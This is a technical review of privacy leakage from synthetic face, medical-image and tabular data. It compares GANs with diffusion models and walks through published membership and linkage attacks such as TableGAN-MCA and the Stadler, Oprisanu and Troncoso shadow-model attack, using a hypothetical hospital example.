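In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) showed that matches between synthetic and real faces can be misleading. They compared nine synthetic datasets with several collections of real photographs, using a threshold at which a network wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of different people. At this threshold, practically every synthetic face matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, even when the generator had never trained on it, which they call phantom leakage.

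Chance accounts for much of the matching between generated faces and training photographs. CASIA-WebFace has 494,000 photographs, so at a false match rate of 0.1%, a new face would match about 494 of them by accident. The results also depend heavily on the face recognition network. One network matched 0.3% of the faces in the HyperFace dataset to someone in a collection of celebrity photographs, while another matched 97.4%.

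Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, uses real people as the yardstick. It averages the scores of five networks and finds how similar each synthetic face is to the closest real one. It then does the same for real people, comparing each with the closest *other* real person:

$$SO = 100 \int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\, F_R(x)\, dx$$

Here f_S is the distribution of the synthetic similarities, and F_R(x) is the share of real similarities below x. The result is the percentage chance that a random synthetic face is closer to its nearest real person than a random real person is to theirs. A score of 50 means no difference, and a higher score indicates leakage. The table gives the scores for the datasets made with GANs and, for comparison, the worst-scoring one made with a diffusion model. Each row uses real photographs that helped to shape the synthetic dataset.

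| Synthetic dataset | Kind of generator | Comparing people | Comparing single images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SynMulti-PIE | GAN | 22.0 | 13.3 |
| SynFace | GAN | 33.3 | 18.9 |
| IDNet | GAN | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| SFace2 | GAN | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| CemiFace | Diffusion model | 93.3 | 53.7 |

SFace2 and IDNet reproduce people from their training sets, but not the training photographs themselves. Their generators were trained with each real person's identity as a label, so they learned to produce particular people on request. The generators behind SynFace and SynMulti-PIE had no such labels, which may explain the difference, although the two pairs also used different training photographs. CemiFace's score is partly an artefact because 5 of the 55 images of each synthetic person are copies of real photographs that its developers added.

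The new measure also changes some earlier conclusions. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier comparison by the same group, found leakage from CASIA-WebFace most apparent in IDNet and in IDiff-Face, a dataset made with a diffusion model. IDNet still scores above 50, but IDiff-Face scores only 15.6 against CASIA-WebFace, which its generator never used.

A dataset that scores below 50 can still expose real people, because the score is an average. If a dataset scores 20, replacing 1% of its faces with those of real people from the training set, each scoring 100, would raise the overall score only to 20.8. Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend looking at the most similar pairs individually to find the few people whom a dataset does expose.

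Another test by the group looked for traces of the real photographs in models trained on the generators' output. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 face-recognition models on one synthetic dataset each. They could always tell from a model's responses which synthetic dataset it had trained on, and in 6 of 11 cases they correctly identified a real dataset behind the generator. The second result is weaker than it looks, because only two of the seven real datasets they considered had been used to train any of the generators, and one generator had used both. Someone who knew this and guessed at random between the two for the other ten would also get 6 right on average.

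### GANs copy less than diffusion models

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues compared five GANs with two diffusion models, all of which other researchers had trained on the whole of CIFAR-10. They generated about a million images from each model and counted how many different training images it had reproduced as near copies.

| Model | Kind | FID | Training images reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
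| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

At equal image quality, the diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images as the GAN. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues also conclude that better models copy more. Among the GANs, the best copied more than the worst, but DiffBigGAN, which had the second-best image quality, copied less than two of the GANs below it.

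GANs also leaked less than diffusion models under membership attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack identified 50% of the training images for diffusion models and under 30% for GANs, even though the attacker had access to the GANs' discriminators.

Diffusion models probably copy more of their training images than GANs do because of how they learn. A diffusion model is trained to recover each training image from a noisy version, while a GAN's generator gets only the discriminator's feedback. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023), in *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, trained StyleGAN and a diffusion model on medical images, and the diffusion model copied more although it had fewer parameters.

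For each model, the table gives the average, over 1,000 generated images, of each image's highest pixel correlation with any training image. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect copy, apart from brightness and contrast.

| Training images | StyleGAN | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23,478 brain-scan slices from 313 patients | 0.930 | 0.985 |
| 91,271 brain-scan slices from 1,195 patients | 0.919 | 0.957 |
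| 5,216 chest X-rays of children | 0.844 | 0.853 |
| 1,300 chest X-rays of children | 0.838 | 0.879 |

The diffusion model's brain images were more or less copies of particular training slices. StyleGAN's correlations are harder to interpret, because brains look so alike that even a new scan would correlate strongly with some training slice. On the chest X-rays, a smaller training set raised the correlation for the diffusion model, as expected, but not for StyleGAN.

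The brain datasets had far more images than the X-ray datasets but much higher correlations. Akbar and colleagues suggest this is because they cut each three-dimensional scan into slices, about 75 per patient, and neighbouring slices are almost duplicates. For a hospital that does the same, the number of patients is a better measure of training set size than the number of images. Pixel correlation would also miss a new image that shows something distinctive about one patient's anatomy, as pixel distance does with faces.

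Other things being equal, these results favour a GAN for a hospital choosing between the two kinds of model. But the GANs that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested each reproduced between 49 and 150 images from a training set of 50,000, and nothing in a GAN's design guarantees that it won't reproduce a particular patient's scan. The researchers found the copies by comparing the output with the training set, so an outsider would have trouble identifying them unless they recognised the person in the picture.

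Replacing a diffusion model with a GAN may also do little to protect the people most at risk. Diffusion models trained by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues reproduced 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, and a StyleGAN that they trained on half of the dataset reproduced 361. The two sets had 244 images in common, about two-thirds of those the GAN copied. If each kind of model copied at random, the overlap would be about 10.

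## TableGAN-MCA: training rows that reappear in synthetic tables

An outsider can rarely tell whether a synthetic face copies a training photograph. A synthetic table offers more clues, because a row of ages and categories can exactly match a real row, and some rows appear many times. *TableGAN-MCA* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used these repeats to guess which synthetic rows were also in the training table. LOGAN and GAN-Leaks need a candidate's record to test, but the attacker in TableGAN-MCA has only the synthetic table and the size of the original one.

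### Counting repeated rows

Hu and colleagues define a membership collision as a synthetic row that equals a training row. They trained a GAN on 31,655 people from the Adult census data and generated a synthetic table of the same size, in which 5,350 rows (16.9%) collided. About 96% of synthetic rows that appeared more than three times collided, compared with about 9% of those that appeared only once.

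Suppose the hospital reduces its table to age band, sex and medication, and releases 1,000 synthetic rows. These are six of the different rows in the release:

| Synthetic row | Times in the synthetic table | Also in the hospital's table? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in her 70s, blood thinner | 41 | Yes |
| Man in his 60s, blood thinner | 28 | Yes |
| Woman in her 50s, beta blocker | 4 | Yes |
| Man in his 90s, steroid | 1 | Yes |
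| Man in his 40s, steroid | 1 | No |
| Woman in her 30s, blood thinner | 1 | No |

The attacker sees only the first two columns. Naming every row that appears more than three times would give three correct answers and miss the man in his 90s. But an attacker without real data doesn't know where to set the cut-off, so Hu and colleagues learn it from a shadow model in six steps:

1. Count how often each row appears in the synthetic table, S, and add the count as an extra column.
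2. Train a shadow GAN on S, as if S were the real data.
3. Draw a shadow table from the shadow GAN.
4. Count the repeats in the shadow table, and label each of its rows according to whether it also occurs in S.
5. Train a classifier to predict the label from the row and its count.
6. Run the classifier on S. Its score for each row estimates the probability that the row was in the original training table.

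The attack assumes that the shadow GAN copies S much as the original GAN copied the real table. This was close to true on the Adult dataset, as 16.0% of the shadow rows collided with S.

### What the attack recovered

The main tests used WGAN-GP on Adult, Lawschool (applications to 25 law schools) and Compas (criminal histories collected by the news organisation ProPublica). The table gives results at the cut-off where 80% of the rows the attack flagged were real training rows.

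| Dataset | Training rows | Synthetic rows that collide | Share of collisions found | Number found | Number found, relative to the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 31,655 | 16.9% | 36.1% | 1,931 | 6.1% |
| Lawschool | 43,011 | 23.9% | 12.7% | 1,304 | 3.0% |
| Compas | 3,694 | 34.0% | 36.5% | 458 | 12.4% |

On Adult, the attack therefore named about 2,400 rows, about 480 of them wrongly. At a stricter cut-off, where 90% of the named rows were correct, it found 962. Giving the attacker ten synthetic tables instead of one raised the share of collisions found at 90% confidence from 22% to 33%.

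Hu and colleagues also attacked CTGAN, its VAE counterpart TVAE, and WGAN-WC, an earlier relative of WGAN-GP. The attack generally worked better against generators with more realistic output. It did poorly against TVAE on Adult and CTGAN on Compas, whose output was also the least useful for training classifiers. Shadow models with a different design from the target's worked about as well as matching ones, so the attacker didn't need to know the target's design.

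Rounding has a large effect on these figures. Hu and colleagues converted unevenly spread numerical columns into categories before training, which makes exact matches more common. When they also grouped the ages in Adult's synthetic table into ten bands, the attack's area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.668 to 0.871. This area is roughly the average share of the attacker's claims that are correct as the attacker goes from naming a few rows to naming them all. Some of the gain is automatic, because random guessing scores the share of rows that collide, which rises when rows are coarser. The attacker also learns less from each match, for example that the training table includes someone in their 30s rather than someone aged 38.

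The hospital's full table would produce few collisions by chance, because 80 ages, two sexes, ten postcodes, 365 admission dates, 30 lengths of stay and ten medications allow about 175 million possible rows for 1,000 patients. Dropping the date and grouping ages into eight bands and stays into three would reduce the number of possible rows to 4,800.

### Rows that many people share

A row that many people share is likely to be in the training table whoever the hospital happened to treat. If a fraction p of the population has a certain row, the probability that at least one of n randomly chosen people has it is

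$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one person in 200 has a given row, the chance that it appears in a table of 1,000 patients is 99.3%. An attacker who knew only that the row was common could guess that it was in the table and almost always be right, without seeing any synthetic data. Removing any one patient from the training data would also hardly change the synthetic table.

The formula may also explain why TableGAN-MCA got stronger as the training set grew, while Chen and colleagues' attack weakened. If one person in 10,000 has a particular row, that row appears in a random table of 1,000 people 9.5% of the time, and in one of 31,655 people 96% of the time. A larger table therefore makes more of the attacker's guesses correct, even if the GAN depends less on each person.

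Hu and colleagues themselves conclude that their GANs generalise and do not memorise. They ran the kind of discriminator attack that Park and colleagues had used to test table-GAN's privacy, and gave it the real discriminator. The attack was right 50.2% to 50.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They present this as a danger, since a GAN that withstands membership attacks can still expose training rows. The same result would also be expected if most of the exposed rows were common.

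On Adult, differential privacy with ε of about 2 reduced the area under the attack's precision–recall curve by only 16%. On Compas, with ε of about 8, the area fell by 48%, but classifiers trained on the synthetic data also lost about 5% of their accuracy. Hu and colleagues call the defence unsatisfactory and suggest that the attack relies on correlations between columns that survive private training. But differential privacy is meant to let such patterns survive, and a row that hundreds of people share doesn't depend on any one of them.

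### Facts about a population and facts about a person

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a smoker, Mr. S. Anyone who knows that he smokes can infer from medical studies that his cancer risk is higher, but the studies were done before he was born, so they can't have violated his privacy.

Cohen and colleagues defined a similar test for reconstruction, called Narcissus resiliency, in *Data Reconstruction* (2024). *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) explains it with an example. If every large collection of images contains the Mona Lisa, an attacker can "reconstruct" an image from any such collection by outputting the Mona Lisa, without learning anything about the collection. The definition therefore counts an attack only if its output matches the actual dataset and would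 not have matched a new dataset from the same source.

Anonymeter, a testing tool from Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, turns the comparison with outsiders into a number:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{control}}}{1 - r_{\text{control}}}$$

r_train and r_control are the attack's success rates on people in the training set and on people left out of it. If 90% of guesses are right for people in the training set and 80% for people outside it, R is 0.5, because the 10-point gain is half of the 20 points still possible.

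TableGAN-MCA reports only the first of the two rates. Hu and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset and used it to check how useful the synthetic data was, but they did not report how many matches they found with it. The first rate was 80% on Adult. If the rate for an equally large group of outsiders had been 76%, R would be 0.17. If it had been 20%, R would be 0.75, and the attack would be a serious breach.

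Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) made this comparison for attribute inference in *SoK*. They trained generators on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset and gave the attacker every column except whether the person had a high income. The score is an accuracy that gives more weight to the rarer answer, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect attack scores 100.

| Method | People in the training set | Outsiders | Gap |
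| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell suppression (drops people with rare combinations, publishes the rest unchanged) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (statistical program) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST (differential privacy, ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

Synthetic data from Synthpop and TabDDPM reveals the incomes of people outside the training data about equally well, but TabDDPM's reveals much more about the people it was trained on. For CTGAN, the gap between those two groups is indistinguishable from zero. This is only mildly reassuring about GANs, because this CTGAN learned so little about income that its output was almost useless for guessing anyone's.

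Experts disagree about how much the outsiders' column matters. Golob and colleagues argue that a correct inference can harm people whether or not they were in the data. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked a panel of 13 privacy specialists, who agreed that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for people in the dataset. The panel added that penalising correct predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". Both positions are compatible with reporting the two columns separately. An employer who correctly guesses someone's illness can do the same damage whether or not that person was in the data, but the hospital can prevent the guess by leaving out the person's record only if the guess depended on it.

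Snoke (2026) points out in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that this comparison is impossible when a dataset covers an entire population, because there are no outsiders. One could still train the generator with and without a particular person's record, though this would take much more computation.

### Unique rows

At 80% confidence on the Adult dataset, TableGAN-MCA recovered 784 of the 1,892 training rows that appeared more than three times (41%) and 510 of the 25,130 that appeared once (2.0%, though the paper gives 0.6%). The 510 rows matter more because each belonged to only one person in the training set, so an attacker who knows most of that person's details could link the row to them and learn the rest.

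A row that is unique in a sample can still be common in the population. Hu and colleagues suggest that the GAN smooths over gaps in the training data. Suppose the hospital treated ten 60-year-old men and ten 62-year-old men who are otherwise identical, but only one such man aged 61. A GAN that has learned the general pattern would produce about ten rows for 61-year-olds too. The attacker could use the repeats to find the one man's row, although the GAN would have produced it without his data. On Adult, about 470 unique rows appeared at least twice as often in the synthetic tables as in the training table, and about 150 at least three times as often.

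To test this explanation, Hu and colleagues took five unique rows per dataset that were overrepresented in the synthetic data. For each row, they trained 20 GANs on the training table and 20 on the same table without that row, then compared how often each group produced it. This amounts to van den Burg and Williams's memorisation score, with the probabilities estimated by counting rows. Including a row in the training table had little effect on how often the GANs produced it, and two of the five Adult rows still appeared often in the output of GANs trained without them.

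This is the right experiment, and it gives better evidence than the recovery rates, but it is very small. Even if the five Adult rows had been a random sample of the exposed unique rows, finding no memorisation among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with memorisation in up to 45% of the rest. Attacks aimed at individuals are a stronger test for people with very unusual records.

### Deleting the matches

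Hu and colleagues propose two defences. Before release, the simpler one deletes every synthetic row that is identical to a training row. The other also excludes such rows during training, so the generator learns to produce substitutes. This second defence preserved the columns' distributions better.

Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, warn that deleting matches itself leaks information. (Platzer works for MOSTLY AI.) Suppose the hospital deletes collisions, and an attacker wants to know whether the 61-year-old was a patient. If he was not, his row should appear about ten times in the synthetic table, and the probability that it would be absent by chance is about 0.005%. Its absence is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that he was a patient, provided the attacker knows from other data how common the row should be.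 The synthetic table would not show this, because the rows for 60- and 62-year-olds would be missing too.

Preventing a generator from copying training rows during training also leaves a gap in its output. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a synthetic release with no exact matches among 9,000 training records but nine among records that the generator never saw. Those nine matches are coincidences, so a match alone doesn't prove memorisation. A rule against repeating training rows could explain why none of the matches were training records.

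### Cluster overlap

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, report leakage from synthetic tables even under differential privacy. Their attacker also has only the generator's output. The attacker draws many rows, groups similar ones into clusters, and picks each cluster's most central row, its medoid. The researchers then measure how far each medoid lies from the nearest real record, and count the attack as successful when the distance is below a threshold τ:

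$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[d_{\min}(m_i) < \tau\right]$$

Here K is the number of medoids and d_min(m_i) is the distance from medoid m_i to the closest real record. The attacker cannot calculate this distance without the real table, so they cannot tell which medoids are close to real people.

Mustaquim and colleagues tested six generators on four datasets, including Adult. They trained every generator on the full dataset, so they had no held-out records to check whether the medoids were closer to training records than to other people's. A medoid is typical by design, so it would lie close to real people's records even if those people were not in the training data, just as the row of a 70-year-old who stayed a week would resemble real patients in any hospital.

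The paper's results for PrivBayes, which builds a statistical model with differential privacy, suggest that closeness is a poor measure of leakage. On Adult, 90% of its medoids were within 0.052 of a real record, and the median distance was 0.014, slightly less than CTGAN's 0.017. These figures contradict the paper's summary, which says that fewer than 10% of the private generators' medoids were within 0.1. Either the software failed to provide differential privacy, or the medoids were close because Adult has many similar people. The second explanation is more likely, since a private generator can still learn where the data is dense. Training on half of each dataset and measuring the distances to both halves would have tested this explanation.

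## Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso: why unusual people are less protected

The most direct way to measure how much a synthetic table depends on one person is to train the generator with and without that person's record. Hu and colleagues did this for a handful of rows to help explain their results. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, used the same comparison to build an attack for an outsider who sees only the synthetic table. They asked whether releasing synthetic data protects people better than releasing the real data. It did for most of the ordinary people they tested, but it made almost no difference for one unusual person.

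### Privacy gain

Stadler and colleagues describe the release as a game. The attacker picks a target and knows that person's whole record. The data holder draws n − 1 other records from the population, then flips a coin to decide whether the last place goes to the target or to another random person. The data holder trains a generator on the n records, draws a synthetic table from it, and flips a second coin to decide whether the attacker gets the real table or the synthetic one. The attacker then guesses whether the target was in the real table. For a table X, the attacker's advantage is

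$$\text{Adv}(X) = \Pr[\text{guess "in"} \mid \text{target in}] - \Pr[\text{guess "in"} \mid \text{target out}]$$

An attacker who gets the real table R only has to look the target up, so the advantage is 1. The privacy gain from publishing a synthetic table S instead is

$$PG = \text{Adv}(R) - \text{Adv}(S) = 1 - \text{Adv}(S)$$

A gain of 1 means that the attacker can only guess, and a gain of 0 means that the synthetic table exposes the target as much as the real one would. Because the first coin is fair, an attacker facing a gain of PG is right 1 − PG/2 of the time, which is 60% at a gain of 0.8 and 85% at a gain of 0.3. The gain is calculated separately for each person, so two patients in the same table can have very different gains.

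### The linkage attack

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the 97-year-old with the 200-day stay was in the hospital's table. The attack uses shadow models and has six steps:

1. Collect a reference table of people from the same population.
2. Draw random training tables from it, each as large as the hospital's.
3. Train a generator of the hospital's kind on each one, draw several synthetic tables from it, and label them "out".
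4. Add the 97-year-old to each training table, train again, and label the new synthetic tables "in".
5. Reduce every synthetic table to a list of statistics.
6. Train a classifier to tell "in" from "out", and run it on the table that the hospital released.

The fifth step is needed because one person's influence is hard to find in a whole table of random draws. Stadler and colleagues tried three lists. The simplest has the mean, median and variance of each numerical column and, for every other column, the number of categories and the most and least common ones. The second has the frequency of every value, and the third has the correlations between columns. The attack can work only if the target changes something on the list and the generator reproduces that change in its output.

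The attacker needs to know which training algorithm the hospital used and how large the tables were. The experiments also gave the attacker 10,000 reference records, ten times as many as the data holder had. According to *ReMIA*, a version of the attack without such reference data is much less effective.

### Random records and outliers

Stadler and colleagues tested CTGAN and two statistical generators, IndHist and BayNet. IndHist draws each column independently from its own histogram, while BayNet uses a Bayesian network to model how columns depend on one another. They used the Adult census records and hospital discharge records from Texas, with 1,000 people in each real and synthetic table. For each dataset, their attacks targeted five people chosen at random and five outliers, who had either a rare category or a number above the 95th percentile. The Texas outliers included patients with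 very high charges and patients with an unusually high risk of death.

| Targets | Generator | Statistics used | Privacy gain | Attacker is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random people, both datasets | All three | All three lists | About 1 | About 50% |
| Three of the five Texas outliers | CTGAN | Simple summary | Below 0.3 | Over 85% |
| The same three | IndHist | Simple summary | At most 0.77 | At least 61% |
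| Most exposed Adult outlier | IndHist | Simple summary | 0.64 | 68% |
| Most exposed Adult outlier | IndHist | Correlations | Below 0.32 | Over 84% |

One outlier consistently had a privacy gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, so the attacker was right more than 99.7% of the time. Publishing CTGAN's output would have protected that person hardly any better than publishing the real table.

The researchers attacked only ten people per dataset and picked the outliers by hand. The experiment shows that a GAN can leave some people almost completely exposed, but it gives no estimate of how many. An average over the ten would have been misleading, because it would have described neither the outliers nor the others.

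### How one record changes the output

An outlier changes a table's statistics much more than a typical person does. If n − 1 patients have stays with mean μ and variance σ², adding a patient who stayed x days changes the variance to

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,(x-\mu)^2$$

In the hospital's table, the other stays have a mean of 9 days and a variance of 16. The variance would typically differ by about 0.7 between two random groups of 1,000 patients. Adding a patient who stayed 10 days changes it by only about 0.02, but adding the 200-day patient raises it from 16 to 52. If the generator reproduces that increase, a classifier given the variance would almost certainly detect it.

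The generator may reproduce only part of an unusual record. IndHist copies the frequency of each value, so a value that one patient in 1,000 has appears in a synthetic table of 1,000 rows about 63% of the time. If that value were the only clue, the attacker's advantage would be 0.63 and the patient's gain 0.37. A gain below 0.005 requires an effect that appears in practically every synthetic table, so the outlier must have influenced CTGAN's output more strongly than an occasional copy of one row could. CTGAN's extra training on rows with rare categories may contribute. Its bell curves may too, since an extreme value can stretch a curve that shapes many other rows.

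A GAN may instead treat a lone patient as noise and never produce anything similar, which protects that patient well. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance which will happen, because the shadow generators supply examples of both cases and the classifier learns the difference. The hospital has a harder task because it must protect every patient against whatever statistics an attacker might choose. Stadler and colleagues conclude that a data holder could predict the privacy gain only by knowing which statistics the attacker will use and which ones the generator will preserve, and that in practice nobody knows either.

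Even IndHist, the simplest generator, which ignores all relationships between columns, gave Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso an unexpected result. On the Adult dataset, attacks using correlation statistics exposed people who were better protected against attacks using the simple summary, and a different person became the most vulnerable. The paper suggests that strong correlations in the real data can survive independent sampling. But independent sampling should remove correlations, so the more likely explanation is that these statistics also depend on whether a rare category occurs at all.

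### Inferring a missing attribute

In a second game, the attacker knows everything about the target except one sensitive attribute. If a row in the table they receive matches only the target, they read the attribute from that row. Otherwise they train a model on the table to predict it. The attacker's advantage is the difference between their success when the target was in the real table and when the target was not. Anonymeter makes a similar comparison with outsiders.

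Stadler and colleagues ran this attack on the five Texas outliers with BayNet and its differentially private version, but not with CTGAN. The synthetic tables protected the patients' length of stay almost perfectly. For race, the privacy gain was small. For the patient they examined more closely, this was because the real table hardly helped the attacker, who did about as well without that patient's record in it. If an attacker guesses correctly 72% of the time with the patient in the real table and 70% without, even perfect protection can yield a gain of only 0.02. A low gain for attribute inference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's advantage on the real data.

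### Comparison with older anonymisation

Stadler and colleagues also compared synthetic data with a procedure based on one that NHS England described. It groups categories, caps high numbers, removes rows with rare values, and enforces k-anonymity with k = 10. Two of the five Texas outliers had privacy gains of at least 0.8 because the procedure was likely to remove their rows. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. BayNet raised the gains of those three to at least 0.48, but it lowered the gain of one of the first two from 1.0 to 0.62. A hospital can tell in advance which patients a row-removal rule will protect, but it has to run the attack to find out which patients a generator protects.

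BayNet's data were also less useful. Classifiers that predicted a patient's risk of death were 72.2% accurate when trained on the real table, 70.5% on the older procedure's output and 68.0% on BayNet's. The outliers' influence on predictions about similar patients also largely disappeared. A study of rare cases includes outliers for this influence, which is also what the linkage attack detects.

*ReMIA* disputes the conclusion that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than traditional methods. It reports that some generators combine realism and privacy better than a method that adds noise to each row. The two studies used different traditional methods, so both results can hold. The three *ReMIA* researchers work at Aindo, whose generator was in the test. On the Adult dataset, that generator's output was about as realistic as that of the statistical program Synthpop and leaked less about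 the most isolated person.

### Finding the people most at risk

Running the linkage attack on everyone is slow, since each target needs its own set of shadow generators. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, needed 1.5 to 6 hours per person, or up to 250 days for a table of 1,000. They therefore looked for a cheap way to choose whom to attack, and settled on the average distance from a record x to its k nearest neighbours in the real data:

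$$V_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_{(j)})$$

Here x₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th closest record to x, and k is 5. The distance d ranges from 0, for identical records, to 1. The people with the highest scores are the most isolated.

Isolation is a better guide than rare values because a combination can be rare even when each of its parts is common. Suppose the hospital treats many 25-year-olds and gives many older patients a blood thinner, but only one of the 25-year-olds takes it. A search for rare ages or rare drugs would miss that patient. The table gives the AUC of a stronger version of the linkage attack, averaged over ten targets for each way of choosing them.

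| How the researchers chose targets | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A rare or extreme value, as Stadler and colleagues did | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Least likely record, if columns were independent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Most isolated | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

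An auditor who attacked ten random people in the UK census data generated with BayNet would have concluded that the data was nearly safe. Attacks on the ten most isolated people had an average AUC of 0.86. These are extreme cases, because Meeus and colleagues chose the most isolated people from the full datasets of 48,842 and 569,741 records. They left tests on GANs for later work.

*The DCR Delusion* (2025) gives a better idea of how common exposure is by reporting a linkage attack on all 1,000 people in an Adult table used to train BayNet. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. Selecting people by isolation score identified vulnerable people more often than random selection did, but it missed many, so people who don't look unusual can be exposed too.

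Deleting the most exposed people before training may not protect the rest. Meeus and colleagues leave open how this would affect synthetic data, but they cite work on other models in which removing the most vulnerable records made the remaining ones more vulnerable. If the hospital removed the 97-year-old from its table, another patient would have the longest stay.

### An attack on the most typical rows

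An attacker without a target cannot aim at outliers. Alshantti, Rasheed and Westad (2024), in *Privacy Re-identification Attacks on Tabular GANs*, assume that a GAN which has memorised a person produces many rows close to that person's. The attacker ranks the synthetic rows by their distance to their five nearest synthetic neighbours and picks the most tightly packed, skipping neighbours of rows already picked. The attacker stops when the number of picked rows reaches 5% of the number of training rows. A picked row counts as a hit if all its categories match those of a real training row and all its numbers fall into the same narrow ranges.

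The table gives the hit rate for CTGAN on four sets of personal and financial records. In the middle column, the attacker trains a second CTGAN on the synthetic table and uses it to produce ten times as many rows. In the last column, the attacker draws that many rows from the original generator.

| Dataset | Columns | Synthetic table only | Imitation GAN | Original generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
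| Taiwan (credit card payments) | 24 | 76% | 63% | 76% |
| Adult | 15 | 34% | 54% | 65% |
| PAKDD (Brazilian bank customers) | 32 | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Lending (loan applications) | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CTAB-GAN, a variant of CTGAN for skewed columns, and CasTGAN, which generates a table's columns one after another, had broadly similar rates. More access didn't mean more people were exposed. On Adult, access to the original generator raised the hits from about 410 to 790, but the picked rows corresponded to only 387 different training records, down from 932.

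The tightly packed rows lie where the real data are dense, and Alshantti and colleagues don't report a hit rate for the half of each dataset they set aside. As with TableGAN-MCA, most of the hits may therefore be rows that many people share. The attack also misses the people the linkage attack exposes, because a lone 97-year-old doesn't produce a dense cluster unless the GAN has copied that person's row many times.

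### CTGAN against other generators

*ReMIA* ran the linkage attack on two records per dataset, the most isolated one and one of median isolation. Each attack required 1,200 generators, each trained on a table of 1,000 rows. The table gives the AUC for four of the generator types. Aindo's figures come from a single run, and the others are averages over several runs.

| Generator | California: isolated / typical | UK census: isolated / typical | Adult: isolated / typical |
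| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTGAN | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| BayNet | 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.82 |
| Synthpop | 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| Aindo | 0.88 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.54 |

For typical records, attacks on CTGAN did little or no better than guessing, while BayNet and Synthpop leaked clearly on at least one dataset. CTGAN's protection of isolated records varied much more. The isolated record was highly exposed in the California data, which describe housing in small districts, possibly because all nine columns are numerical and a single extreme value can widen a numerical column's range.

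CTGAN retained a trace of that record even though it lost most of what makes the table useful. A classifier trained to separate CTGAN's rows from real ones had an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00 on all three datasets, and models trained on CTGAN's rows did much worse than models trained on real ones.

The researchers designed the ReMIA test because 1,200 training runs are impractical for most organisations. It needs two:

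1. Split the real records into two groups and train a generator on each.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic tables apart, and continue until it has overfitted to them.
3. Show the classifier the real records. If it can tell which group a record came from, the generators have passed on traces of individual records.

The test's scores correlated with the linkage attack's results on typical records (rank correlation 0.64), but only weakly on isolated ones (0.17). CTGAN scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on the three datasets. A hospital that ran only this test would learn that its typical patients were fairly safe, but it would learn almost nothing about the 97-year-old. The researchers mention aiming the test at outliers as a possible next step.

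They didn't run the full linkage attack on diffusion models because it would have taken too much compute. *FERMI* (2026) compares three diffusion models under a simpler attack and reports that leakage depends on the design. TabDDPM, which adds noise directly to the table's values, leaked the most on all three datasets. TabSyn, which first compresses each row with a VAE, leaked less.

### The case for CTGAN

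The most favourable recent study of tabular GANs is *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* by Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026). They compared CTGAN, its successor CTAB-GAN+, TVAE, and Mixup, which blends pairs of real rows. They repeated the experiment with 30 random splits of each of three datasets, so that the results would depend less on any one choice of training data. They ran four attacks, including the Monte Carlo attack and van Breugel and colleagues' density ratio attack.

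The AUC reached 0.8 against Mixup but stayed below 0.6 against the other three for every attack. Classifiers trained on the GANs' output lost little accuracy on Adult but did noticeably worse on a credit dataset of 1,000 people. Fantino and colleagues conclude that CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ offer the best balance of usefulness and privacy.

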